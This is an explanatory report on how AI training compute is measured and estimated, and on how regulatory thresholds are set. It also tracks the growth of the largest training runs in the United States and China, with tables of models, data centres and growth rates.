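# Projected FLOP counts of the largest AI training runs in the United States, China and Europe through 2040

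## What does a training run's FLOP count measure, and how is it estimated?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is usually measured in floating point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. According to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, training took about 5×10^17 FLOP for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and about 3×10^23 for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26. Governments now write such totals into law, and analysts use them to compare companies and countries, but developers rarely publish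 them. Most available totals are outside estimates, most of which come from one of two short formulas.

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the network takes in a stretch of tokens and predicts the next one, then a program measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens in a phase called pre-training. In the next phase, post-training, they tune the model on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for successes. Both phases use graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, often many thousands at once. Nvidia's H100 is commonly used as the standard for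 comparison.

A FLOP count is a total, like the distance on a car's odometer, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, or about 10^15, when it works with 16-bit numbers. One hour at that speed would give 3.6×10^18 FLOP. Papers do not always distinguish the two quantities. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) uses "FLOPs" for both, so the reader has to work out which is meant.

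### Estimating from the model's design

Suppose a network has N parameters. To process one token, it multiplies an incoming number by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N for the whole network, and engineers call this step the forward pass. The backward pass, which works out the corrections, costs twice as much, because each parameter enters two calculations. One carries the error back to the preceding layer of the network, and the other finds the correction to the parameter itself. That adds 4N. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, add the two passes together and multiply by the number of training tokens:

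training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The European Commission (2025) works through the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (3.8×10^9) × (3.3×10^12) ≈ 7.5×10^22 FLOP.

Many recent models need one adjustment. In a mixture-of-experts model, the network contains many specialised sub-networks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. The idle experts perform no arithmetic for that token, so N must be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer disclosed unusually much, is the standard case. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

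6 × (37×10^9) × (14.8×10^12) ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6×10^25, eighteen times too high. Other estimates are close to the correct figure. Malagon and colleagues use 3.0×10^24, and *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gets 2.9×10^24 from its own cost model. The figure is only precise enough to state as about 3×10^24.

The formula leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the others in the same text and needs more computation as the text gets longer. For most models so far, this omission makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, Erben and colleagues found 3.8×10^25 FLOP with the simple formula and 4.06×10^25 with a detailed count, so the formula's result was about 6 per cent lower. Meta trained that model mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens. If developers moved to training mainly on texts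 of 100,000 tokens or more, the gap would grow and estimates would need a longer formula that includes attention.

### Estimating from the hardware

The other route ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that training achieves. It is well below 100 per cent because chips wait for data to arrive and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which sets out the rules for the group's database, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs. Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20 to 60 per cent.

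Take 100,000 H100s that train for 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is:

100,000 × (9.89×10^14) × 0.35 × (8.64×10^6) ≈ 3.0×10^26 FLOP

xAI's site in Memphis became the first cluster to reach 100,000 H100s in July 2024. Erben and colleagues say that leading runs usually last two to four months, a range that includes a hundred days. In that time, 100,000 H100s would perform 2.6×10^26 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation and 3.4×10^26 at 40 per cent. Uncertainty about utilisation therefore causes less error than not knowing how many chips were used or for how long.

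Because companies own chips of several makes and generations, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The A100, its predecessor, has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s and counts as roughly 0.32 H100-equivalents. The 25,000 A100s on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 equal about 7,900 H100-equivalents.

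At 35 per cent utilisation, one H100-equivalent delivers about 3×10^21 FLOP in 100 days. A 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP therefore needs about 3,300 H100-equivalents, a run of 10^26 about 33,000, and a run of 10^27 about 330,000. A company with 330,000 H100-equivalents also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments, so its stock gives only an upper limit on the size of its largest run.

DeepSeek also published its chip-time, so the two formulas can be checked against each other. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.6×10^9 chip-seconds, on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Dividing 3.3×10^24 FLOP by that chip-time gives 3.4×10^14 FLOP/s per chip, which is 35 per cent of the H100's 16-bit peak and within the expected range.

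The agreement is partly luck. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and Malagon and colleagues put the H100's 8-bit peak at 2,000 trillion FLOP/s, about double the 16-bit figure. DeepSeek's utilisation was only about 17 per cent against that peak. An outsider who knew the GPU-hours and the 8-bit format and assumed the usual 35 per cent utilisation would have estimated 6.7×10^24 FLOP, twice the figure from the model's design.

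The two estimates rarely differ by much more than this when the inputs are public. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically agree, and differ by no more than a factor of two even where an analyst has to guess some inputs. Epoch AI counts operations whenever it can, because a hardware estimate usually requires a guess at utilisation. Erben and colleagues instead recommend the hardware method to regulators, because cloud providers can help confirm chip numbers and developers need not reveal their model's design. Each choice suits its user, since developers know their own utilisation, which Epoch AI usually has to guess.

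### When the developer discloses nothing

For many leading models, neither formula has reliable inputs because the developer has not published a parameter count, token count or chip-time. Epoch AI then estimates training compute from benchmark scores. Using models whose compute and scores are known, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each of many benchmarks, then reads off the compute that would match the scores of the model in question. Where possible, it combines the result with evidence about the developer's hardware.

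This method assumes that developers get similar results from similar compute. A developer with better methods or data will score higher, so the method will overestimate how much compute it used. Epoch AI reduces this error by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency. It also warns against using these estimates to study how compute relates to performance, because that would be circular.

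Epoch AI's database gives each entry one of three labels, which correspond to 90 per cent confidence intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. GPT-4 is labelled speculative because its estimate rests on second-hand reports about hardware and duration. For a model with a central estimate of 10^26 FLOP, that label would mean anything from about 3×10^24 to 3×10^27. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4× per year since 2010. At that rate, an error of 3× equals about nine months of growth, and an error of 31× equals more than two years. Rankings of individual models with undisclosed compute are therefore unreliable, though a trend across many models is more reliable if the errors are not all in the same direction.

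### What belongs in the total

Even a developer with perfect logs has to decide what to count, though number precision is easy to handle. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the 100,000 H100s above could perform 6×10^26 FLOP in 8-bit format at the same utilisation. The European Commission and Epoch AI both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The reason, according to Erben and colleagues, is that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of FLOP in 16-bit numbers.

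The compute used in reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because developers seldom report how many tokens the model wrote, including those in discarded attempts. The model makes many attempts at a task. Writing each token takes only a forward pass, at 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it adds the usual 6. The missing count matters little for DeepSeek-V3, because all post-training took 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours, under 0.2 per cent. For R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20 per cent of the compute budget. They add that they would not have predicted such a shift a year earlier, and that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models to have shared detailed information. As this share rises, estimates that cover only pre-training may fall further below the true total.

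Developers also use compute outside the run itself when they generate synthetic training data with models, train a large "teacher" model so that a smaller one can learn from its outputs (distillation), or run experiments that fail. The most important official rule on counting compute is the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act. The Commission accepts both formulas and asks for an estimate accurate to within 30 per cent. For the largest models, the starting principle is that developers count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of non-public synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. But there are broad exceptions. The count excludes failed experiments, evaluations, the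 training of teacher models and the training of the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for a much wider count because a narrow one invites gaming, above all through distillation. A developer can use a lot of compute to train a teacher model, train a student on its outputs with much less, and report only the student's compute. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which was distilled partly from a model in the R1 series. Its widely quoted budget of about $6 million left out R1's training. DeepSeek's report discloses that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Casper and colleagues praised the Commission's draft guidelines for counting teacher models, but the final version exempts those models.

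| Does the rule count it? | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it only reduces risks to society |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes, if the data are not public | No, if the data are reusable | Yes |
| Training a teacher model | No | No | Yes, unless it was already openly available |
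| Abandoned branches | No | No | Yes |

Erben and colleagues defend the narrow count on practical grounds. They argue that nobody can reliably tell from a dataset which model wrote it, or say how much of a teacher model's compute to attribute to the student, and that abandoned experiments resemble general research more than the making of one model. The narrow count is the better choice for outside estimates because the wider total is almost never available. However, it makes a developer that relies on a teacher model appear to have used less compute than it did.

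### Why laws draw lines at 10^25 and 10^26

Legislators want to single out the most capable models before anyone has used them, and training compute is one of the few measurements available at that stage. A developer can calculate it when planning the run, outsiders can check it against hardware, and it tends to rise with capability. A high compute threshold also exempts small developers, who could not afford to reach it.

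The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model against theft. The developer can challenge the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, that is the typical compute used to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, but it bases its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to impose fines since August 2026.

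The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has no physical basis. Erben and colleagues think the EU chose it because it matched the most advanced models at the time of drafting. In the 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, since rescinded, American officials sought to control exports of the parameters of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Hardly any model had used that much at the time.

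Fixed compute thresholds quickly become outdated. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Erben and colleagues therefore advise the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 and review it twice a year. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since they let a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP (analysts who adjust for this use the term "effective compute"). The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when changes in technology make it necessary.

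### Which region a run belongs to

In the regional figures that follow, a run belongs to the region where the developer's parent company has its headquarters. Europe means the EU, the UK, Norway and Switzerland. Epoch AI instead records the country of the developing organisation and marks some organisations as "multinational". Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) uses the location of the main organisation to which a system's authors belong.

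For most developers, every convention gives the same answer. The main exception is Google DeepMind, whose home laboratory is in London but whose parent, Alphabet, is Californian. Under the headquarters rule, its runs count as American only from the date Google bought it. DeepMind published its first Atari-playing system in December 2013, weeks before the purchase, so that run is European. The AlphaGo systems of 2015 and 2016 are American, although they came from the same London laboratory. If Google's Gemini models counted as British, Europe would appear to be near the frontier because of an American company's money and chips.

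The opposite difficulty arises when a European company rents a data centre abroad. If a Paris firm trains a model on chips in Texas, the run counts as European, even though the electricity and building permits are American. Headquarters better indicates who pays for a run and controls the finished model, but location better indicates which power grid and government can delay it, so location needs to be stated separately wherever the two differ. A power shortage in Europe therefore limits what companies can train there without directly capping the largest European run.

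## How large are the biggest American runs, and how fast have they grown?

The largest American training run with a published estimate is the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5×10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 used five years earlier. American companies have held the world record for almost all of that time, so growth in the American record is also growth in the world record.

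The table shows successive American records among the notable models that Epoch AI tracks. It leaves out Google's Minerva and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which each raised the record by less than 10 per cent.

| Released | Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Rise over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 3.1×10^23 | – |
| September 2021 | FLAN 137B | Google | 2.0×10^24 | 6.5× in 15 months |
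| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 2.5×10^24 | 1.3× in 7 months |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1×10^25 | 8.4× in 11 months |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0×10^25 | 2.4× in 9 months |
| February 2025 | Grok-3 | xAI | 3.5×10^26 | 7× in 14 months |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0×10^26 | 1.4× in 5 months |

The only foreign model to interrupt the series was Jurassic-1-Jumbo, which the Israeli company AI21 Labs presented in August 2021. Its training took 3.7×10^23 FLOP, a figure Google passed three weeks later.

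The record has risen mostly in three jumps of six- to ninefold each, which account for about four-fifths of its growth on a logarithmic scale. Between jumps, it rose by only about a third in the 18 months before GPT-4 and not at all in the 14 months before Grok-3.

Several of these figures are uncertain. An earlier list from Epoch AI put xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6×10^26 FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released the same month, at 6.4×10^25. The newer estimates are 3.5×10^26 and 2.1×10^26, so revisions alone cut xAI's estimated lead over OpenAI from about sevenfold to less than twofold.

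The Grok 4 figure of 5×10^26 FLOP also rests on thin evidence. Epoch AI estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on xAI's statements about Grok-3 and an assumption about how far the company had scaled up. Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements are often vague. At 35 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, 246 million hours would give only 3.1×10^26 FLOP. Reaching 5×10^26 would take 57 per cent of the chips' 16-bit peak, which is above the usual range, or 29 per cent of their 8-bit peak, which is ordinary. The estimates of hours and FLOP are consistent if xAI did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit format.

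### How a growth factor is fitted

The simplest estimate of the growth rate compares two models, GPT-3 and Grok 4. The base-10 logarithm of training compute rose from 23.49 for GPT-3 to 26.70 for Grok 4, an increase of 3.21 orders of magnitude over 5.1 years, or 0.63 a year. By this estimate, the record grew by a factor of about 4.2 per year (10^0.63).

Two points waste most of the data, and an error in either one tilts the line. Analysts therefore fit a straight line through many models:

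log10(training compute) = a + b × date

The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude by which training compute grows per year, so the annual growth factor is 10^b. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a slope of 0.7 for leading language models since 2020, which is 5× growth per year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

The analyst also has to choose which models to include. There are too few record-holders to use alone, and their compute estimates are more likely to be too high, because an upward error helps put a model at the top. Analysts often compromise by including every model that was near the top when it came out. Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it ranked in the top ten by training compute at its release, so the threshold rises as models grow. The 5× figure uses the top five.

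Epoch AI gives that figure a 90 per cent interval of 4× to 6×. Such intervals come either from the standard error of the slope or from bootstrapping, which redraws the sample of models at random hundreds of times and refits the line each time. Both methods measure only the scatter of the models around the line. They also assume that no important model is missing, which is less likely to be true now that developers publish so little.

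### How the start date and the selection move the slope

In May 2024 Epoch AI fitted lines to several selections of models. The table sets those results beside the group's later ones.

| Models included | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.4× or 4.7× | 4.3× to 5.2× |
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7× to 4.6× |
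| Top 10 at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× |
| Top 10, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6× to 4.9× |
| Top 10, with those systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8× to 4.1× |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4× to 12.2× |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1× to 7.3× |
| Top 5 language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4× to 6× |

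The first row has two values because Epoch AI gives 4.4× in its headline and 4.7× in its results. The interval is for 4.7× but also contains 4.4×. This is the most widely quoted rate, but it describes 428 models of every size, many of them far below the record, so it is not the growth rate of the largest runs. The fitted line accounts for only 60 per cent of the variation among the 428 models.

The measured growth rate for language models depends heavily on the start date. In 2017 they were small compared with the largest game-playing and image systems, and developers spent the next three years catching up with what the hardware already allowed. A trend line that starts in 2017 includes this catch-up and shows growth of 9.5× a year. The rate for the top ten language models falls to about 5× a year if the line starts in mid-2020, when GPT-3 had brought language models level with the rest of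 the field.

For frontier models of all kinds, growth slowed around 2018. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early researchers could scale up quickly because their small experiments used far less than their hardware's capacity, whereas runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. The size of the slowdown depended on whether the estimate included AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind Go-playing systems that used most of their compute on simulated games. Including them lowered the later growth rate from 4.2× to 3.3×. This no longer seems to be a problem, since the newer list puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5×10^20 FLOP, a tenth of what Google had used for a translation model a year earlier.

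The number of models in the top group matters much less. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the single largest model to the top 20 and found similar growth rates. Individual companies' top models also grew at roughly the same pace, about 5× per year for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and about 7× for Meta, though OpenAI's interval runs from 3× to 10×.

Epoch AI checked its growth rates by projecting forward from GPT-3. At 4× per year, the largest model should have reached 1×10^25 FLOP by March 2023 and 4×10^25 by that December. At 5× per year, it should have reached 3×10^25 and 8×10^25. GPT-4 (about 2×10^25) and Gemini Ultra (about 5×10^25) fell between the two projections. Extending the calculation to July 2025 gives 3.7×10^26 at 4× and 1.2×10^27 at 5×. Grok 4 also falls between these figures, but close to the lower one.

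That check makes the method look a little better than it is, because Epoch AI already knew the answer when it chose the rates. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI estimated growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× a year for frontier models. Over the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, those rates give projections of 1.2×10^26 and 6.1×10^27 FLOP. The true figure was between the two, but the higher projection is fifty times the lower one.

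### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI fitted a separate line to three of the four factors in the hardware formula, for frontier models since 2018:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | 41% |
| Length of run | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | 27% |

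The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. Multiplying the three rates gives 3.6× per year, less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly for the same period. The results differ because developers disclose different details for different models, so each figure comes from a different sample. Utilisation may have contributed another 1.1× per year, but data on it were available for only 22 models.

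Epoch AI estimates that training runs for language models have grown 1.4× longer per year since 2020, slightly below the 1.53× rate for the longer period. It still attributes about a third of all scaling to longer runs, but that share is based on the 1.53× rate. At 1.4× per year, longer runs account for only about a fifth of the 5× annual growth in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Either share is large enough to matter because run length cannot keep growing. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense.

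The clusters have grown more slowly than the runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected data on 500 systems and fitted growth trends to those that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened. Between 2019 and early 2025, performance grew 2.5× per year, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6× per year. The leading system in 2019 was Summit, a US government machine in Tennessee with about 28,000 chips and a power draw of 13 megawatts. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 chips and a draw of about 300 megawatts. Power demand doubled every year, and hardware cost rose 1.9× per year, reaching about $7 billion for Colossus.

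Companies' systems grew faster than those of governments and universities. Pilz and colleagues found growth of 3.0× per year when they counted only company systems, at whichever number format gave the highest speed. Multiplying that by 1.4× for longer runs gives 4.2×, the rate at which the largest runs grew after 2018. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, but it includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest runs.

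The same study found that the largest company systems had about ten times the performance that the largest runs needed. Part of the gap comes from counting 8-bit speeds, which many developers did not use for training. The rest exists because companies seldom used their whole machine to train one model for months. xAI came much closer to doing so with Grok 4, whose 246 million chip-hours equal 51 days on all 200,000 chips of Colossus.

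### What the runs cost

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training cost $490 million, or 246 million H100-hours at a rental price of about $2 each. Spreading the purchase price of the chips over their useful life and adding the cost of electricity gives the same figure.

According to Epoch AI, the cost of training has been rising 3.5× per year. Compute has grown faster, at about 5× per year, because chip performance per dollar has also improved, by 1.49× per year since 2023 (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2). Most of the growth in compute since GPT-3 has therefore come from higher spending. An older estimate, which Pilz and colleagues cite, put the rise in cost at 2.4× per year, so either growth in spending has sped up or the earlier figure was too low.

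These sums cover only the final run. Epoch AI finds that companies use many times as much compute on experiments, failed attempts and models they never release.

### What the largest data centres could train

Since Grok 4, data centres have been easier to follow than models, because analysts can see buildings and cooling equipment in satellite images and read planning permits. Epoch AI keeps a dated list of the largest AI data centres, and all the record-holders are American. The last column below shows the calculated FLOP each site could perform in 100 days if its owner used every chip for a single run, at 35 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision. The figures would double in 8-bit format.

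| Date of record | Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 200,000 | 6.0×10^26 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 | 9.0×10^26 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 | 1.1×10^27 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 | 1.4×10^27 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 | 1.5×10^27 |
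| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 | 2.1×10^27 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 | 2.3×10^27 |
| By November 2026 | Colossus 2 | xAI | 1,500,000 | 4.5×10^27 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's November figure for Colossus 2, which is also in Memphis. Its owner, xAI, is now called SpaceXAI. A 100-day run on the whole site would use nine times as much compute as training Grok 4 did.

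From August 2024 to May 2026, the record for computing capacity at a single site grew 3.3× per year, and Colossus 2 is roughly on that trend. The growth rate is uncertain because it is based on ten data points. When Epoch AI varied the capacities and dates within their likely errors, it ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× per year. Power has grown more slowly because newer chips do more computation per watt. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the single-site record doubles every ten months for power and every seven months for computing capacity.

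A data centre may not use all its computing capacity for training. Besides its owner, Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, and any of the three may be using its share to answer customers' requests. A developer can also link several sites for one run, but Epoch AI calls this uncommon and says companies have demonstrated it only below the frontier scale. The 4.5×10^27 figure is therefore a reasonable upper limit for a 100-day run on one site at 16-bit precision, but nobody has shown that such a run took place.

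### Has the record stalled since Grok 4?

In the seventeen months from Grok 4 to December 2026, growth of 5× per year would have raised the record almost tenfold, to 4.8×10^27 FLOP, and growth of 4× per year would have raised it to 3.5×10^27. Yet Epoch AI's published pages list no run larger than Grok 4. The group's summary for outside readers, which links to survey data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. That sentence may date from the spring, since the same page lists New Carlisle as the largest data centre, which it stopped being at the end of May.

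At least part of the pause in 2025 was real. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before, and continuing that trend would have put GPT-5 at around 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI did not have enough spare chips for a run that large. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months, while OpenAI also needed GPUs for customers and experiments.

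GPT-4.5 had also disappointed many users, and OpenAI could get comparable gains for a small fraction of the cost by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model. According to Transformer, this advantage was already shrinking, because post-training compute had grown so fast that its cost was approaching that of pre-training. Josh You did not expect a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

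The chip shortage has since eased a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by then, so OpenAI's share was roughly 2 to 3 million. A 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 330,000, or 11 to 17 per cent of OpenAI's total. The same run would have needed half of OpenAI's total a year earlier.

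Money isn't an obstacle for the richest developers either. If training costs had kept rising 3.5× per year from Grok 4's level, a run would now cost about $2.9 billion. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and that its compute spending is growing 4× per year, compared with 3× at OpenAI.

Secrecy is a better explanation for the lack of new figures in 2026, because outsiders' methods no longer work on the newest models. In tests on models whose compute was known, Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. But the group does not apply this method to reasoning models, which also use a lot of compute when they answer, so their scores may relate differently to training compute. It therefore listed OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as probably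 above 10^25 FLOP, with no figure for any of them. A model trained with several times as much compute as Grok 4 could be on sale today without appearing in any table of records.

Even so, the record has probably fallen behind the 5× trend. A model released by December 2026 most likely finished its main training by the autumn. The largest site at the end of May, Meta's Prometheus, could have delivered 2.3×10^27 FLOP in 100 days using every chip, which is half the compute needed to stay on the trend. To close the gap, a developer would have had to train in 8-bit format, run for much longer or link several sites, while giving up almost all revenue from other uses of the chips.

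The older pattern that Pilz and colleagues found implies an even lower estimate. If the largest run again used a tenth of the largest system's performance, a site like Prometheus would correspond to a run of about 5×10^26 FLOP, no larger than Grok 4's. On that view, xAI exceeded the usual ratio in 2025, and the other developers have been catching up since.

A reasonable estimate for the largest American run as of December 2026, including undisclosed runs, is 1×10^27 to 2.5×10^27 FLOP, though no developer or outside analyst has confirmed a run of that size. The growth rate since GPT-3 depends less on the size of the record than one might expect. It has averaged 3.1× per year if Grok 4 still holds the record, and 4.4× if someone has used all of Colossus 2 for 100 days without disclosing it.

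## How large are the biggest Chinese runs, and how fast have they grown?

Chinese runs are much smaller than American ones. The largest with a published estimate trained Doubao-pro, a 2024 language model from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Epoch AI estimated from the model's parameter count and dataset size that training took about 2.5×10^25 FLOP, a twentieth of the figure for Grok 4.

Many Chinese developers publish the number of training tokens and let anyone download their models, so outsiders can estimate the compute for these runs more accurately than for most American ones. Except for Doubao-pro's, the totals below come from the formula 6 × parameters × tokens.

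| Released | Model | Developer | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Doubao-pro | ByteDance | – | – | 2.5×10^25 |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8×10^24 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10^24 |
| April 2025 | Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8×10^24 |
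| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0×10^24 |
| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4×10^24 |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8×10^24 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 49 billion | over 32 trillion | 9.4×10^24 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 104 billion | 32 trillion (assumed) | 2.0×10^25 |

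The active parameter and training token counts for Kimi K2 and V4-Pro are the developers' own figures, from the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) and from DeepSeek. For Kimi K3, GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives 104.2 billion active parameters out of 2.78 trillion, but the token count in the table is an assumption based on V4-Pro's. If Moonshot used only as many tokens as for K2, the total would be 9.7×10^24 FLOP. K3's total would exceed Doubao-pro's only if Moonshot used more than 40 trillion tokens.

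All the calculated totals leave out post-training. K3's total in the table therefore excludes the compute Moonshot used to train nine teacher models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and to distill them into a single model.

### How fast the Chinese runs have grown

Epoch AI compared the growth in training compute of Chinese language models with that of models from the rest of the world, using its data up to 7 January 2025. It counted a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers was headquartered in mainland China. Within each group, it kept the models that ranked in the top ten by training compute at release, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. It then fitted a trend line to each group, allowing the line to bend once if that improved the fit.

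The growth trend for the largest Chinese models changed in October 2021. After that, training compute grew 2.9× per year in China and 4.8× per year elsewhere. These estimates use the ten largest models, but using only the single largest gave similar rates of 3.1× and 4.2×. A different rule for choosing the best-fitting trend line gave 3.5× for China, with a sudden jump in April 2021. Epoch AI warns that its coverage of Chinese models may be worse, although it thinks few of the largest are missing.

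On the main fit, the largest runs in the rest of the world used about eight times as much compute as China's in January 2025. At its own pace of 2.9× a year, China would have needed two years to reach that level. The rest of the world was growing faster and had made the same eightfold increase in 1.4 years. Statements that China is a certain number of years behind can therefore refer either to the time China would need to reach the rest of the world's current level or to the time since the rest of the world was at China's current level.

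The 2026 models suggest that growth has since slowed. Qwen2.5-72B was the largest 2024 run in the table with disclosed inputs, and 19 months later V4-Pro exceeded it by only a fifth. If K3's estimate is right, the record for such models grew about 1.7× per year from September 2024 to July 2026. Even if Moonshot had trained K3 on 45 trillion tokens, the rate would be only 2.0×.

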